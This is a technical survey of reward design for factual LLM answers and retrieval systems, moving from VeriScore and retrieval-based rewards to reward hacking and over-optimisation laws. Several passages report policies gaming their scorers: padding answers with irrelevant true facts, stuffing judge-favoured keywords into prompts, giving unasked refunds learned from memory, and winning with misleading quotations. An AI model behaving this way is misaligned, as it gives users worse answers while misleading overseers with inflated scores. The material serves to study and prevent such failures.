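In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) built a faster version of VeriScore that scores an answer in under five seconds using 32 graphics processors. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers from memory. An early version of the model learned on its own to pad its answers. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, gave no details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

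The researchers therefore added two terms to the reward:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the reward weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, so that answer scores 0 on the first term. It also slightly favours longer answers, since two supported claims out of two score 0.67 and twenty out of twenty score 0.95.

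The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Support only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Support and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
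| Support and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The reward for support and detail produced the highest share of supported claims and the lowest win rate. A developer who looked only at factual accuracy and the number of facts would have chosen the model that answered questions worst. The researchers found that this model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

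The last row shows how the balance depends on the weights. The researchers subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation, so λ and μ kept their stated sizes. With natural logarithms, going from 10 to 43 supported claims adds 0.14 to the reward when λ is 0.1, which is more than the 0.1 for winning the judge's comparison, but only 0.014 when λ is 0.01.

No person checked these results, because human verification would have cost an estimated $4 per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for the reward and the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned the quirks of one scorer. However, both the reward and the final evaluation followed the VeriScore procedure.

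### Training on the absence of contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a lenient all-or-nothing reward called a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They took real requests to OpenAI's models and stored up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, a search picked the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a 32-billion-parameter model compared them with the whole answer in one pass. The reward was 0 if the model found a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because the method doesn't split the answer into claims, it processed answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

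The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a KL penalty. For comparison, they trained other copies with VeriScore or with a judge's rating of general quality. The last column comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
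| Judge's rating of quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| No contradiction | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

For long answers, the all-or-nothing reward was only about three points better than VeriScore, though the gap was nine points on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its clearer advantage was that it avoided the VeriScore model's 23% drop on AlpacaEval. Part of that drop may come from the baseline, which appears to have used VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary. The drop occurred even though the researchers planned to stop training when a model lost more than 10% on any general benchmark.

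The reward made answers shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. So the model mostly dropped claims it had been getting wrong.

An obvious weakness is that a claim passes if the documents don't mention it. The promise about the repair desk wouldn't lower the retailer's agent's score, and a policy could learn to make claims that nobody can check. The final evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, and their share fell, so that didn't happen here. But the retailer's documents cover far less than the web, and an invented promise can be costly, so the retailer would probably want the strict version for anything the agent commits the company to.

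An answer of "I don't know" also passes the check against retrieved evidence. The trained model abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, when the prompt allowed it to. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

An abstention earned a reward of 1, the same as a right answer, so the model could never earn more by attempting an answer. It kept answering because the KL penalty held it close to its original habit of doing so. In a separate test with the penalty's coefficient at 0.001, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001, so a developer can't assume that a value that works in one run is safe in another. A more direct remedy would be to have a judge recognise abstentions and give them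 a reward of, say, 0.5, so that the agent should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Further tests suggest that neither leniency nor a binary score is enough on its own. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction led to less relevant answers, and a version of VeriScore that gave 1 above a threshold of 0.5 and 0 below it made answers less useful. Chen, Asai and colleagues credit the combination of a binary reward and a check of the whole answer. Later work, such as *Only Say What You Know* (2026), treats both kinds of reward as standard baselines.

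In both experiments, the policy answered from memory and only the scorer searched. The policy learned which of its own facts to rely on. The experiments didn't test whether the same rewards would teach a search agent to read its sources more carefully.

### Earlier systems: people judge answers with quotations

Before automatic checks were practical for training, developers asked people to judge answers together with their evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and save quotations, which it then used as references in its answer. Raters compared pairs of answers, and the references let them judge accuracy without doing their own research. They could also annotate individual qualities, but the reward model learned only from their overall choice of better, worse or equally good.

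The best version generated 64 answers and returned the one with the highest reward-model score. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser. With the references removed, other raters preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit replies 69% of the time.

The raters saw only the evidence the model had chosen. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The raters also had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, so the researchers didn't measure directly how common these were. The model sometimes relied on poor sources, as when it was asked whether a wish would succeed and answered that one can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

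*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that made the evidence easier to check. Each answer came with a quotation, which the software restricted to text that appeared word for word in the source. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better of two answers. The researchers trained a reward model on 33,000 such pairs. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so that it had the same information as the raters.

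An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. If the agent quotes "You may return items within 30 days" and the next sentence on the page sends buyers of audio goods elsewhere, neither the rater nor the reward model can tell that the quotation is misleading. GopherCite's support labels also depended partly on what raters already knew, because the instructions told them to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. An expert and a novice could therefore label the same answer and quotation differently.

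Raters found 80% of the best GopherCite model's answers both plausible and supported on 115 short factual questions, and 67% on 121 questions that called for explanations. Replacing the lowest-scoring third of answers with "I don't know" raised these figures to about 90% and 80%. The agent abstains when the reward model's score falls below a threshold, so a developer can change how often it abstains without retraining it. But GopherCite was no more truthful than before on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because a document can support a false answer. WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which Nakano and colleagues attribute to the search engine's filtering and to instructions for raters to favour trustworthy sources.

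### Citations and users' preferences

Those raters were contractors with detailed instructions, and ordinary users may pay less attention to the evidence. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where two anonymous models with web search answered the same request and the user could vote for one. They collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in seven weeks, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model that included differences between the two answers, such as length and number of citations.

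Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.21. To find out whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each one with the page it cited:

| Type of citation | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | 0.29 |
| The page is irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
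| The page contradicts the claim | No significant effect |

An irrelevant citation was therefore associated with almost as large an advantage as a supporting one. The coefficients allow this comparison, but they don't give the value of one extra citation because they apply to normalised differences. The result for contradictions is harder to interpret because a sample of this size could miss a real effect.

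These are correlations, since Miroyan and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations. The votes weren't random, though. In a sample of 100, three experts agreed with the users 68% of the time when neither side declared a tie.

A reward model trained on such votes would probably learn to reward citations whether or not they support anything. The policy can produce an irrelevant citation much more easily than a good one, because it doesn't have to find the right page or change a false claim. The retailer's agent might link every sentence to the general returns page, and its predicted approval would rise. Nobody has yet shown this by training a policy on the Search Arena votes, but WebGPT's developers had already worried that citations make an answer look more authoritative than it is.

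The retailer can prevent some of this by checking each citation against its claim and counting predicted approval only if the citations pass. Removing the links before the reward model scores an answer would also stop the model from rewarding answers for having more links, but good links would then earn no credit either.

### Truth, support and citation

A single "factuality" score can combine three separate qualities: whether the answer is true, whether the retrieved text supports it, and whether the cited text supports it. Suppose the retailer has extended the limit for opened audio goods from 14 days to 21, but the search index still contains an old page with the 14-day limit.

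| Page the agent retrieves | Answer | Page it cites | True? | Retrieved text supports it? | Cited text supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old audio page | 14 days | Old audio page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Old audio page | 21 days, from memory | Old audio page | Yes | No | No |
| New audio page and delivery page | 21 days | Delivery page | Yes | Yes | No |
| New audio page | 21 days | New audio page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

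A reward for answers that the retrieved evidence supports gives full marks to the false answer in the first row and none to the true answer in the second. If the scorer searches the same outdated index as the agent, both the fractional and the all-or-nothing reward train the agent to tell a customer on day 20 that she is too late. A source that was wrong from the start has the same effect.

The third row shows why the scorer must check the citation itself. If it only checks whether any retrieved passage supports the answer, it will miss the wrong link, and a customer who follows that link will find nothing about returns. The scorer should also look beyond the passages that the agent retrieved or cited. If the agent reads only the general returns page and answers "30 days", that page supports the answer, and the scorer will find the exception for audio goods only if it runs its own search.

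If the index holds both audio pages, a scorer with only two verdicts may accept either limit, depending on which page its search returns first. A third verdict, "conflicting evidence", at least reveals the problem, and the retailer can then add a rule to prefer the newer page or send the conflict to staff.

*FARCA* (2026) describes a reward that scores truth and support separately. A rollout gets +1 or −1 for its final answer, plus a reliability-weighted average of how well the evidence supports each fact in its reasoning. A third term checks the format. Training uses the sum of the three terms, but the developer can still see which one is rising. Scoring the final answer requires a known correct answer. For the retailer, that answer has to come from somewhere other than the documents being checked, such as a recent staff decision or the warehouse's record of which returns it accepted.

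## Tuning the retriever, prompt and memory around an unchanged model

A company that rents its language model through an online service often can't train the model, but it can use the scores that would have trained it to choose search settings, prompts and stored notes instead. The retailer, for example, could use its record of right and wrong answers to make its search engine rank the page on opened audio goods above the general returns page.

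### Training the retriever on the answers that follow

A retriever usually turns each question and document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the documents whose embeddings best match the question's. Developers have mostly trained retrievers to find documents that people consider relevant, but those aren't always the documents that help a model answer. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, tried several retrievers on Natural Questions. At least one retriever led the model to a right answer for 77% of the questions, but the best single retriever did so for only 43%.

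R3 trains the retriever and leaves the language model, Llama3-8B, unchanged. For each training question, the retriever fetches 20 documents. A document is a good example if the model answers correctly when given only that document, and a bad one otherwise. Generating an answer for every document throughout training would be slow, so R3 generates answers only once, before training, for 100 documents per question. It also records the probability the model assigns to the reference answer given each document. During training, a document counts as good if it makes the reference answer more probable than any of the bad documents from before training did, and bad if it makes the answer less probable than any of the good ones did.

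Suppose the reference answer is "14 days". The model assigns this answer probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20 when given two pages that led to wrong answers, and 0.15 and 0.60 when given two that led to right ones. A new page that results in a probability of 0.40 is a good example, and one that results in 0.10 is a bad example. R3 discards a page that results in 0.18 because it could be either.

Training then lowers the loss

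loss = −log( e^f(q, d⁺) / Σ e^f(q, d) )

where q is the question, d⁺ is a good document, f measures how well two embeddings match, and the sum covers all the documents in the batch, including the bad example. (A second term does the same with questions and documents swapped.) The reward therefore only sorts documents into good and bad. Zhou and Chen call the method reinforcement learning because many of the documents come from the retriever's own latest searches. Combining these with the stored examples worked better than using either alone.

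Each update also changes how the retriever embeds documents, so the stored embeddings of the whole collection go out of date. R3 avoids recomputing them all by first searching a fixed index of the word fragments in each document, then embedding only the documents this search returns. Training took less than a day on four GPUs.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one document per question. The last two columns give this percentage for other models using the retriever that had learned from Llama3-8B.

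| Test | Llama3-8B, before and after | Phi-3-mini, before and after | Mistral-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.2 → 47.8 | 44.1 → 46.6 | 43.9 → 46.1 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0 → 65.8 | 64.6 → 65.6 | 58.2 → 59.8 |
| HotpotQA | 39.1 → 47.1 | 44.1 → 45.7 | 42.4 → 41.8 |
| PubHealth (fact-checking) | 63.5 → 69.5 | 48.2 → 45.3 | 50.1 → 46.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.9 → 59.2 | 84.5 → 85.1 | 69.8 → 69.2 |

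The new retriever raised Llama3-8B's fact-checking score by six points and lowered the scores of both other models. Zhou and Chen found that the benefit to other models on this test rose at first and then declined, while Llama3-8B kept improving. The retriever was apparently learning to find documents that lead one particular model to the right answer, rather than the best evidence. The retailer would have to repeat the training whenever it changed its language model. A delivery page that happens to mention "14 days" could also count as a good document, as it could under the answer-match reward for searches.

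### Learning from one success or failure at a time

R3 needs a reference answer for every training question. Pan, Li and Wang (2025), in *Online-Optimized RAG for Tool Use and Function Calling*, describe a method that needs only to know whether the item that the system chose was the right one. An item can be a document or a tool. The system chooses item i with probability

pᵢ = e^(q·θᵢ) / (e^(q·θ₁) + e^(q·θ₂) + …)

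where q is the question's embedding and θᵢ is the item's. After each attempt it changes every item's embedding:

new θᵢ = old θᵢ − η · (pᵢ − sᵢ / pᵢ) · q

Here η sets the speed, and sᵢ is 1 if the system chose item i and it was right, and 0 otherwise.

For the headphones question, say the general returns page has a probability of 0.5, the audio page 0.3 and the delivery page 0.2. If the system chooses the audio page and succeeds, the bracket is 0.3 − 1/0.3 = −3.03, so that page's embedding moves towards the question by 3.03η. The other two move away by 0.5η and 0.2η. If the system chooses the general page and fails, all three move away, even the audio page, because a failure doesn't show which page would have been right. Dividing by p makes up for this, and on average the audio page moves towards the question by 0.7η per update. However, unlikely successes cause large jumps. A right page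 with a probability of 0.01 would move by about 100η when chosen.

After about 3,000 updates, the share of correct tools among the top ten results on the UltraTool benchmark rose from 74.5% to 82.6% with one embedding model and from 83.6% to 86.8% with a stronger one. The gains on FiQA, a collection of financial documents, were under two points. On MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 68%.

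The method assumes the feedback is right. Pan and colleagues suggest it could come from users' thumbs up and thumbs down, but if a customer approves the wrong answer, "30 days", the method would move the general returns page closer to questions about headphones. The next customer who asked would be more likely to get the same wrong answer.

### Searching for better settings

A RAG system also has settings, such as the length of the passages, how many to fetch and which model reorders them. *Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoRAG-HP, a 2024 system that tuned three of these settings with a bandit, the same kind of algorithm that earlier work used to choose reward weights. *AutoRAGTuner* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to predict which settings are worth trying next. It tuned two settings of an ordinary RAG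 system and three of a more complex one, and the share of the needed passages that appeared in the top five results rose by 5% to 8%.

These methods use only the total score of each trial, so they don't distinguish a search that missed the right page from a model that misread it. Agentic AutoRAG makes this distinction by testing each configuration on a fixed exam whose questions come with the passages that contain the answers. In the headphones example, rollout B, which never found the audio page, would count as a retrieval failure, and rollout D, which misquoted it, as a generation failure. One language model summarises the failures. Another reads the summary, along with public rankings and prices of models, and proposes the next configuration.

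Strand and colleagues gave each method 30 trials on a 100-question exam, repeated the search ten times, and tested the best configurations on 300 new questions. The table gives the average percentage of answers that a judge marked correct.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 77.4 | 27.0 | 70.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 78.4 | 30.1 | 72.4 |
| Language model that sees only past settings and scores | 81.9 | 29.8 | 78.0 |
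| Full system | 82.5 | 33.0 | 79.0 |

On HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, most of the gain over Bayesian optimisation came simply from having a language model propose the settings. The diagnosis and the rankings together added a point or less on those two datasets, and about three points on MuSiQue. More trials didn't always help. On HotpotQA, the configurations that led after 20 trials scored 83.5% on the new questions, one point more than those that led after 30. That may be chance, but such a decline could not be seen from the best exam score, which can't fall as trials are added.

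In a separate test on healthcare documents, the system reached a median accuracy of 77%, compared with 71.5% for the best alternative, and cost 58% as much per question. Both accuracy figures were measured on the exam questions used in the search, not on new ones. With 100 questions, chance can easily move a configuration's score by four points, and picking the best of 30 favours configurations that scored well by luck. The alternatives benefited from the same selection, so the comparison is more believable than the 77%.

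The language model is "unchanged" only in that nobody retrains it. The search could choose among 35 models to write the answers, so some of the improvement may come from choosing a better model.

### Choosing which lessons to remember

An agent can store lessons from past tasks and read the relevant ones before a new task. The retailer's agent might save the note "Check whether a product category has its own return limit". As the collection grows, the agent needs a rule for choosing among its notes. The obvious rule is to pick the notes most similar to the current task, but similarity doesn't measure whether a note has ever helped.

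Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, describe a score with three parts:

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · ( u + κ · √(ln N / n) )

The agent ignores lessons with a similarity below 0.4. The lesson's past usefulness, u, starts at 0.5 and is updated to (1 − β)u + β × success after each task that used the lesson, where success runs from 0 to 1. The last term is an exploration bonus that favours lessons the agent has rarely tried. Here n is the number of times the agent has retrieved this lesson, N is the total number of retrievals, and κ sets the size of the bonus and is 1 in the experiments.

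With α = 0.5 and N = 100, take a proven lesson with a similarity of 0.8, a usefulness of 0.9 and 50 retrievals, and a newer one with a similarity of 0.7, a usefulness of 0.5 and only 2 retrievals:

| Lesson | Similarity part | Usefulness | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Newer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 1.36 |

The agent tries the newer lesson. If the lesson's usefulness is still 0.5 after 18 more tries, its score drops to 0.84 and the proven lesson is ahead again.

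As with an outcome reward, a lesson gets credit whenever the task succeeds, even if it didn't help.

RetroAgent also trains the language model with GRPO and adds a reward for partial progress, so its results don't measure the memory alone. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, the better of its two versions completed 95.6% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 82.3% in WebShop, a simulated online store. Ordinary GRPO completed 77.3% and 66.9%. Zhang and colleagues also list figures from earlier work for MemRL, which updates a memory but never changes the model. MemRL completed 21.4% and 9.2%, compared with 16.9% and 0.8% for the original model without memory. The conditions may have differed, but for a small model the training seems to have mattered far more than the memory.

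### An experiment with 729 configurations

Tuning the parts together is harder because the number of combinations multiplies. Paul (2026), in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe*, tested whether an agent with an unchanged model could learn the best combination while it worked. He gave a controller six levers with three settings each, which makes 3⁶ = 729 configurations:

| Lever | Settings |
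|---|---|
| Prompt style | Direct, structured, reflective |
| Tools or retrieval | Never, when needed, always |
| Memory | None, similar successes, successes and failures |
| Planning | None, brief plan, plan and revise |
| Checking | None, final check, check each step |
| Maximum steps | 2, 4, 6 |

The reward is a weighted sum of the usual kind:

R = w₁ · success + w₂ · verifier score + w₃ · compliance − w₄ · unsupported claims − w₅ · tokens / 1000 − w₆ · delay / 1000

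The paper doesn't give the values of the weights. A program judged success using unit tests for coding, a state check for tool use and exact match for question answering. A cruder measure of unsupported claims counted overlapping words, and only in the question-answering tasks.

Paul compared two online learners, which adjust their choices after every task, with random choice and with a static prompt. One learner was a bandit and the other used REINFORCE. For the static prompt, he fixed a sensible configuration and had the software library DSPy pick worked examples for it, using a few labelled tasks and the same verifier. The static prompt was therefore tuned too, but before the test. These are the success rates:

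| Task | Model | Random | Static prompt | Bandit | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Tool use | Claude Haiku | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tool use | Claude Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Coding | Claude Haiku | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
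| Question answering | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Question answering | Claude Haiku | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Question answering | Claude Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In Paul's tables, both online learners beat the static prompt on tool use with Qwen and on coding with Haiku, although he writes that the static prompt matched or beat them for every kind of task and every model. Neither result is good evidence for online learning. Each Qwen score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so 0.68 and 0.56 are 17 and 14 successes. On coding with Haiku, random choice also beat the static prompt, scoring 0.94, so the learners may have gained nothing from learning.

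The tool-use results suggest that the learners barely learned to avoid useless configurations. A third of the configurations give the agent no tools, which makes the tasks impossible, so random choice can succeed at most about two-thirds of the time. The learners did about that well or worse. Both treat each of the 729 configurations as a separate option, so they learn nothing from a failure with one configuration that lacks tools about the other 242. In the main runs, each learner had 25 to 60 tasks. A learner that scored each setting separately would have only 18 values to learn, although it would miss interactions between the levers.

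Paul also ran the learners for 300 tasks with Haiku, and they still averaged only 0.61 to 0.65. REINFORCE improved slowly, reaching 0.74 over the last 50 tasks, far below the static prompt's 0.96. The static prompt also used fewer tokens, 285 per task compared with 680 for REINFORCE in the main test.

This preprint by one researcher reports a small study of 120 tasks that cost $7.62 to run. The tool-use tasks are synthetic. The study supports his advice to start from a good static prompt and only then let a controller adjust it, but he hasn't yet tested a learner that starts that way.

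### LinkedIn's customer-support agent

LinkedIn has tuned an agent around an unchanged model on a much larger scale. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, which runs during a conversation, the agent decides when to search the company's help articles and product documentation, and answers from what it finds. The outer loop usually runs once a week and searches for a better system prompt. The model, GPT-4o-mini, and the snapshot of the documents stay fixed during a round.

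In the outer loop, a language model writes a set of prompts from LinkedIn's business rules, and a program scores each one on a test set and keeps the best. The program then combines pairs of these, makes small random changes, and scores the new generation. If a prompt breaks a business rule, the program removes it or scores it zero. On a set of 30 support requests, the best prompt's accuracy at deciding between a search and a human consultant rose from 66.7% to 73.3% in two generations, an increase from 20 correct decisions to 22.

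Separate evaluators score qualities such as grounding in the documents, understanding of the customer's intent, correct use of tools and quality of translation. Some are fixed rules and others are judges. A "consensus layer", which LinkedIn adjusts from time to time to match human labels, combines the scores, but the paper doesn't give the formula or the weights. It does report what happens when a signal is missing. Three trained reviewers labelled 100 support chats without knowing which version of the agent had produced them. The automatic evaluation agreed with their labels this often:

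| Automatic evaluation | Agreement with human labels (%) |
|---|---|
| All signals | 87 |
| Without completeness | 86 |
| Without relevance of the retrieved content | 82 |
| Without grounding | 76 |
| One overall score only | 67 |

Asking a judge for a single overall score worked worst, which is a reason to keep the signals separate even if a program later adds them up.

In production, LinkedIn randomly assigned users to the new system or its previous agent for two weeks. The share of product and technical questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellations completed without one rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. With more than 13,000 users in every group, chance is unlikely to explain these gains. But the new system had a different prompt, retrieval and evaluation loop, so the test doesn't show how much the prompt search contributed. Unlike T-Tech, LinkedIn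 doesn't report repeat contacts. It reports that satisfaction scores and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't get worse, but gives no figures.

The paper's summary lists a third gain under the live test, a rise from 38.2% to 68.8% in the accuracy of routing customers to the right team, but according to a note in the results, this was measured on a fixed set of 356 labelled decisions. Unsupported claims fell from about 5% to under 0.1%, as judged by GPT-4.1 on 100 past conversations. GPT-4.1 judges also supply scores for the outer loop, so that drop may partly reflect what GPT-4.1 scores highly. Wang and colleagues all work at LinkedIn, and they report no check by anyone outside the company.

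### Reward hacking through context alone

A system can exploit a faulty score even when the model's parameters are fixed, because the model's behaviour also depends on its input, and every method here uses scores to change that input. In 2024, Pan and others (not the group behind online-optimised RAG) showed that a feedback loop can raise a metric by changing only the context.

Later work has found the same thing in prompt optimisers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that revised an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score for the agent's explanations. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a set passage full of them. The scores rose, but the explanations were no better. The judge had looked reliable because it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune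 it, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

Prompt hacking is more common with some optimisers than with others. In *PrefPO* (2026), a judge looked for signs of hacking in prompts for tasks with strict formatting rules. It flagged 86% of the prompts revised by an optimiser called TextGrad, 37% of those revised by the paper's own method, and 12.8% of the originals. The judge flagged some originals because it defined hacking broadly. For example, it flagged one for asking for a reply in English, which the scoring didn't require. This broad definition doesn't easily explain the gap between the two optimisers.

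Memory has the same problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a service agent that offers refunds to customers who haven't asked for one, because refunds had gone well in its stored experiences. Without the memory, none of the models tested behaved unsafely. In the customer-service scenario, particular incidents could also trigger the change abruptly. The researchers wrote the stored experiences themselves in some of these tests, so the results show that memory can cause the behaviour, but not how often a live system would build up such a memory.

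*TAME* (2026) traces the mechanism to the rule for keeping memories. If an agent keeps whatever scored well, it accumulates shortcuts along with good strategies and retrieves the shortcuts more and more often. This would happen with RetroAgent's formula if the retailer measured success by customer ratings. The lesson "Offer a refund if the customer sounds annoyed" would start with a usefulness of 0.5. With β at 0.1, ten delighted customers in a row would raise that to 0.83, and the agent would then apply the lesson to similar complaints.

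Changing the text around a model has the advantage that people can read it. Somebody at the retailer could spot the lesson about refunds and delete it in a minute. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that a small change in a prompt can have effects that are hard to predict from reading it. These methods also have nothing like the KL penalty. Limiting the number of words that change wouldn't replace it, because changing just "when needed" to "never" in an instruction about searching would stop the agent from looking anything up.

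## How training raises the score without raising quality

A prompt optimiser that stuffed explanations with a judge's favourite keywords, a chatbot that kept saying goodbye and a model that padded its answers with trivial truths all earned higher scores without doing better work. All three are cases of reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the idea precise by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

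score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the judge's consistent overrating or underrating of features such as length or self-praise, and noise is its random error. Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias in the scores of the policy's answers rises during training while the answers' average true quality stays flat or falls. This definition is strict because it excludes a policy whose answers improve slightly, even if most of the increase in its score comes from bias.

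The general principle is Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines a narrower term, over-optimisation, as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. It also cites a 2022 result by Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. No practical reward meets that condition, so developers need to know how much damage an imperfect one will do.

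### Why a high score favours errors

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so picking the highest score selects for both. With noise alone, the result is disappointing but not harmful. If quality and noise are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, the expected quality of an answer is

score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

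When answer quality and scoring error both have a variance of 1, error makes up half of a high score on average. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives an average score of about 2.5, but an average quality of only 1.25. Average quality still rises as the number of answers grows.

Bias can make quality fall. Suppose the retailer's agent gets the return limit right in 48% of its answers, and a judge gives these 8 out of 10. Another 50% are plainly wrong and get 4. The remaining 2% are wrong but include an exact quotation from the general returns page, and the judge gives them 9. The retailer samples n answers to each question and sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n:

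| Answers sampled | Average score of the chosen answer | Chosen answer is right (%) | Chosen answer has the misleading quotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.02 | 48 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.97 | 87 | 10 |
| 16 | 8.28 | 72 | 28 |
| 64 | 8.73 | 27 | 73 |

The score keeps rising as the number of samples grows, but accuracy peaks at five samples and by 64 is well below where it started. A larger sample almost always includes a right answer, but it is also more likely to include a misleading quotation, which then gets the highest score. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, made stronger because each update makes the misleading quotation more common in the next batch.

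### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

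They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL distance between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.81 for 5 samples and 3.17 for 64. These formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000.

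Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one and peaked at almost the same KL distance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so the safe distance differs between the two methods.

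The gold model is itself a model, and if it shares a bias with its proxies, the curves don't show the resulting harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO, which skip the separate reward model, also over-optimise. The same formula fits their curves, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, based on a simplified model in which the qualities of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain in true quality can't exceed

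σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

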